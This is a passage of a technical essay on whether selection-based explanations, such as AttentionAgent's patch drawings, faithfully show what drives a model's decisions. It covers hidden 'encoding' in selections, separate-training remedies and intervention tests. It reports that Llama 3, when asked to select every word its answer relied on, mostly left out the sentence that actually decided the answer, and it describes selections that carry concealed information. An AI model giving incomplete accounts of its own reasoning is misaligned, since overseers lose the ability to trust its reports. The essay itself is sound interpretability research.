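They also tested two trained models by replacing single words in film reviews with near-synonyms. People judged that 91 of 100 checked replacements kept the same sentiment. Among replacements that left the model's prediction unchanged, the selection changed in 33.5% of cases for one model and 22.6% for the other. In the less stable model, about 70% of the changes affected a word other than the one replaced. This resembles the altered vote, in which a change in one place moves the selection elsewhere.

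People could not predict these changes. After seeing ten examples, graduate students with machine learning experience tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, against the 40 expected from guessing.

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use the term "Trojan explanation" for a selection that carries information in a way its viewer would not expect. To look for such information, they trained a separate network to predict a model's decision from only the pattern of selected positions, without the words. For IMDB film reviews, it was right 69% of the time for one jointly trained model, compared with 50% for guessing. For news articles on four topics, it was right 41% and 42% of the time for two such models, compared with 25% for guessing. This shows that the pattern contained information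 about the answer, though, as they acknowledge, it does not prove that the models' predictors used it.

They also list eight things that a highlight might mean to a viewer. One, which they consider unlikely to occur to anybody, is that the pattern of marks alone is enough for the predictor to decide. This is always true in AttentionAgent, because the controller receives only that pattern. Tang and colleagues say so openly, but a person who sees a white square around a kerb marking will naturally assume that the controller has access to the marking itself.

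### When the selection encodes the answer

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained L2X, a method in which a selector and a predictor learn together, to recognise handwritten digits from a single pixel. It reached 96.0% accuracy, even though one pixel's brightness gives almost no information about which digit an image shows. The selector recognised the digit and encoded it in the location of the pixel it chose. There are 784 pixels to choose from, so the choice can carry up to $\log_2 784 \approx 9.6$ bits, and identifying one of ten digits takes only about 3.3.

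Their test for this, EVAL-X, trains a second predictor on randomly chosen pixels. Because the random choices don't depend on the digit, this predictor cannot learn to infer the digit from which pixels were chosen. Given L2X's selected pixels, it scored 11.4%, barely better than guessing.

Jethani and colleagues also describe inputs that steer the selection without appearing in it, which they call control flow features. For example, a blood test for heart damage might determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts a patient's outcome. A selector can read the blood test, choose the right image and leave the test out of its selection. They proved that this solution scores better in joint training that penalises larger selections. In artificial data where one such input mattered in every case, three jointly trained methods selected it only 24% to 62% of the time. The third patch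 in the altered vote has a similar role, since it determines which patch wins but never appears in the drawing.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn this idea into a definition. Let $v$ be a set of inputs, $a$ their contents, and $E_v$ a variable that equals 1 when the method selects exactly that set. The method encodes if, for some selections that it makes with positive probability, the answer $y$ and $E_v$ are dependent given the contents. In such a case,

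$$q(y \mid x_v = a,\, E_v = 1) \neq q(y \mid x_v = a).$$

In words, knowing that the method selected these inputs gives more information about the answer than their contents do. The answer $y$ can be the true label or the model's own output, so the definition also applies to an agent's actions.

Suppose a controller steers left when it receives the first patch's position and right when it receives the second's. Suppose also that the third patch's key is 1 in half of all frames and −1 in the other half, with everything else fixed. The first patch then looks the same in every frame, so the probability of steering left given only its contents is one half. Knowing that the selector chose it raises the probability to 1. The entire one-bit decision therefore comes from the selection rather than the pixels in the patch.

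In a text classifier, it is a fault for the selection itself to encode information, because the words are supposed to carry it. In AttentionAgent, the choice of patches is the only channel to the controller, so the agent could not play without such encoding. The drawing of the selected patches shows a set of coordinates, so it is a mistake to look for the reason for an action in the pixels inside the squares.

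### Training the parts separately

Training a selector and a predictor separately might prevent them from developing a private code, if the code arises because they learn together. Jain and colleagues proposed a method called FRESH that does this. FRESH first trains a model to classify whole texts, then scores each word using that model's attention weights or gradients. A selector keeps the highest-scoring words, or the passage with the highest total score, and a new classifier learns from these selections alone. The table compares the F1 scores of the best version of FRESH and a model that reads the full text. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

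| Task | Share of text kept | Full text | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Results of medical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Reading comprehension | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 |

The loss in accuracy is often small, but even with separate training, the pattern of positions still carried some information. In Jacovi and Goldberg's test, the pattern alone predicted FRESH's decisions on news articles 35% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, although the margin on single-sentence sentiment was only about 2 points. Jain and colleagues also acknowledge that their method cannot readily explain why the selector chose a particular passage.

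Jethani and colleagues train their predictor on random selections, as in EVAL-X, and fit the selector to that predictor. This method, REAL-X, classified 93.8% of the handwritten digits correctly and still scored 86.7% under EVAL-X. In the artificial data, it selected the control flow feature every time.

REAL-X can still encode when it has to keep its selection small. Puli and colleagues built images from four patches, two of them coloured and two showing a cat or a dog. The colour determined whether the upper or the lower photograph set the correct answer. When they allowed REAL-X only one patch, it selected the photograph that set the answer in every image and left out the colour. AttentionAgent also has a fixed limit, though its ten patches make that limit less restrictive.

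The same images show that standard tests can miss encoding. ROAR removes the selection, retrains a model on what remains and gives a high score if the model does badly. EVAL-X gives the average log-probability of the correct answer. STRIPE-X, which Puli and colleagues introduced, subtracts a penalty for encoding from the EVAL-X score. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Selection | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
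|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the photograph it points to | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| The lower photograph every time | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the photograph the colour points to | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

ROAR is a form of erasure, which tests whether removing the important parts changes the decision. It gives the encoding selection in the last row the same score as the complete selection in the first. EVAL-X separates those two but rates the encoding selection above a fixed choice that hides nothing. Only STRIPE-X puts the encoding selection last. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) also reports ways to fool EVAL-X. Its encoded selections of ten tokens from film reviews scored 83.7% accuracy, above the cutoff for detecting encoding.

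Asking a model to select everything its answer depends on does not reliably work either. Puli and colleagues had the language model Llama 3 judge short film reviews, some of which ended with an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They told it to select all the words its answer was based on. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that described the film but omitted the closing sentence that determined which adjective applied.

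None of these remedies is easy to apply to AttentionAgent, whose selector and controller evolve together. A controller trained as in REAL-X would receive the positions of randomly chosen patches. Since it gets no pixels, those positions would tell it nothing about the frame, and it could not learn to steer by them. Following FRESH's order of training is possible, by fixing the selector first and then evolving a controller to suit it. That would stop the selector from adapting to the controller, but unselected patches would still influence which patches are selected.

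Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order. The predictor first decides using the full text, and the selector then looks for a few words from which the same predictor reaches the same decision. The selection then serves as evidence for a decision it cannot have caused. Zheng and colleagues object that this runs the predictor on texts with missing words, which may produce arbitrary answers. Using this approach in AttentionAgent would also mean giving the controller the whole frame and abandoning the design.

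A smaller change, scoring each patch from its own pixels alone without votes from other patches, would remove the influence shown in the altered vote. Editing an unselected patch could then change the list only by bringing that patch into the top ten. Where patches overlap, the edit could also bring in a neighbour or alter a selected patch that shares the edited pixels. The drawing would then show the patch responsible for the change. However, the selector could no longer score a patch relative to the rest of the frame, and the effect on the game score is an open question.

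### The best case for the drawing

Zheng and colleagues' argument is about selectors flexible enough to compute the whole decision themselves. AttentionAgent's selector has just 1,184 parameters and computes only weighted sums and a softmax. The other patches in a frame can change which kinds of patch rank highest, but because the scores ignore position, they cannot make the selector pick the top left of the screen unless a patch of the right kind is there. The selector also has no memory, so it cannot carry information from one frame to the next.

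These limits make an elaborate hidden decision unlikely, but a simple one is still possible. In the altered vote, a selector with a single number for each key and query changes which of two patches it selects because of a third. Evolution might produce a similar selector if it helped the agent, for example one that favours one kind of patch in bright frames and another in dark ones.

The narrow channel is a weaker defence, because it limits how much detail can reach the controller but still has room for a decision already made during selection. The choice of ten patches can carry at most 69 bits, while a choice among TakeCover's three actions takes less than 1.6. L2X passed on a digit using less than 10 bits.

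The controller receives exactly the selected positions, which is the strongest point in the drawing's favour. If a program logged the ten positions in order at every step, anyone could reproduce every action in the episode by running the controller on the log, without the game. A saliency map does not allow this. The published pictures record less than such a log because they show one frame at a time and indicate rank only by shading, but both problems are easy to fix.

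A log would also let researchers answer some questions about the controller exactly. For example, they could change one patch's logged position to 4 pixels further left and rerun the controller to see whether the car would still have turned. A neighbouring patch position is usually an ordinary input for the controller, unlike the blurred frames used to make many saliency maps.

The logged positions and the controller's weights fully determine each action, so they explain the controller's part in it, as far as anyone can interpret those weights. They do not explain why the selector chose those positions, a choice that depends on the whole frame. Zheng and colleagues argue that a useful explanation has to cover both the selection and the decision that follows it. They compare selected words to the list of numbers that feeds the last layer of an image classifier, which is also the only input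 to the final step but which people rarely regard as an explanation.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AttentionAgent, because a position on the screen has an obvious meaning, unlike most entries in such a list. Even so, a position's meaning for the controller is not obvious. The ordinary agent follows the road edges that its squares mark, while the agent evolved in noise appeared to avoid the places that its squares marked. The two drawings look alike, so only experiments on the controller can establish how it uses the marked positions.

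### Measuring faithfulness by intervention

AttentionAgent is easier to test than most networks because an experimenter can change the frame, the list of positions or the controller's memory, and either hold the other two fixed or let them change in response. The table lists five tests and the results to expect if the patches drawn on the current frame accurately show what the whole policy relies on.

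| Change | Keep fixed | Expected effect on the action |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels outside all selected patches | Memory | Rare |
| The same number of pixels inside selected patches | Memory | Much more frequent |
| Any pixels, with the original list passed to the controller | List and memory | None |
| One or more positions in the list | Memory | Frequent |
| The memory, replaced with one from another moment | List | Small |

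The comparison between the first two rows matters most. Let $r_{\text{out}}$ be the share of frames in which an edit outside the squares changes the action, and $r_{\text{in}}$ the share for an edit of the same size inside them. If $r_{\text{in}}$ is much larger, the squares mark the parts of the frame that matter most to the policy, although the rest can still affect its actions. If the two shares are similar, the squares correctly show the controller's input but are a poor guide to what affects the policy. The gap between the shares measures how well the squares show what the policy depends on. The third row's result follows from the equations, so any other result would point to an error in the program.

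Replacing grass with random noise would be a poor edit because the selector tends to pick noise, so the edited area might enter the top ten. Pixels copied from the same part of another frame would be more natural. The experimenter should also record when an edited patch enters the list, since the new drawing shows that effect but not the effect of a changed vote.

Changing the list is difficult because the controller always expects 20 numbers, and none of them can mean "no patch here". Setting a patch's coordinates to zero would place it near the top left corner, so a better replacement is the position that held the same rank in another frame. Testing one position at a time could also mislead. If two selected patches overlap, the controller may need either one but not both, and replacing just one would change nothing. Camburu (2020) shows in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* that a single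 prediction often has more than one correct explanation in terms of its inputs. Replacing positions in groups would reveal such cases. A program could also search for the smallest group of positions that produces the same action when the others are replaced. This would apply Jacovi and Goldberg's reversed procedure to the controller alone.

Atrey and colleagues recommend changing the game's state instead of the pixels, so that the game draws the new frame. They distinguish three kinds of change. A distortion alters the pixels but not the game state. A semantics-preserving change alters the game state but keeps the feature of interest intact, for example by mirroring a symmetrical scene. A "fat-hand" change also alters that feature, so its effect is hard to interpret. The blob and side bars that Tang and colleagues added to CarRacing are distortions under this classification.

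One of their experiments shows why such tests are needed. In Amidar, enemies near the player seemed brighter on the saliency map, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats. But when the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away, the saliency hardly changed. For the five enemies, the correlation between distance and saliency ranged from −0.06 to 0.04.

They also recommend stating a hypothesis in three parts: which thing is salient, what the agent has learned about it and what behaviour results. For CarRacing, one hypothesis would be that the selector picks kerb markings, the controller has learned to locate bends from their positions, and the car therefore begins to turn. Removing the markings from an otherwise identical track would test the claim about the selector. Giving the controller the markings' original positions while keeping the markings off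 the screen would test the claim about the controller. If the car turned late without the markings and on time with the restored positions, the results would support both claims.

Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated interventions would not work well on recurrent agents, because such agents can memorise. This concern applies to AttentionAgent because it has an LSTM, so an edit at one step can still affect the action many steps later. The experimenter can avoid this by saving the memory before each edit, computing one action with the edit and one without, and then restoring the memory before continuing the game. To measure longer effects, the program could copy the whole game at that point and run both versions.

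Tang and colleagues report none of these measurements, and they record only the final game score in their tests with changed scenes. All five tests could use the weights they released and need no further training.
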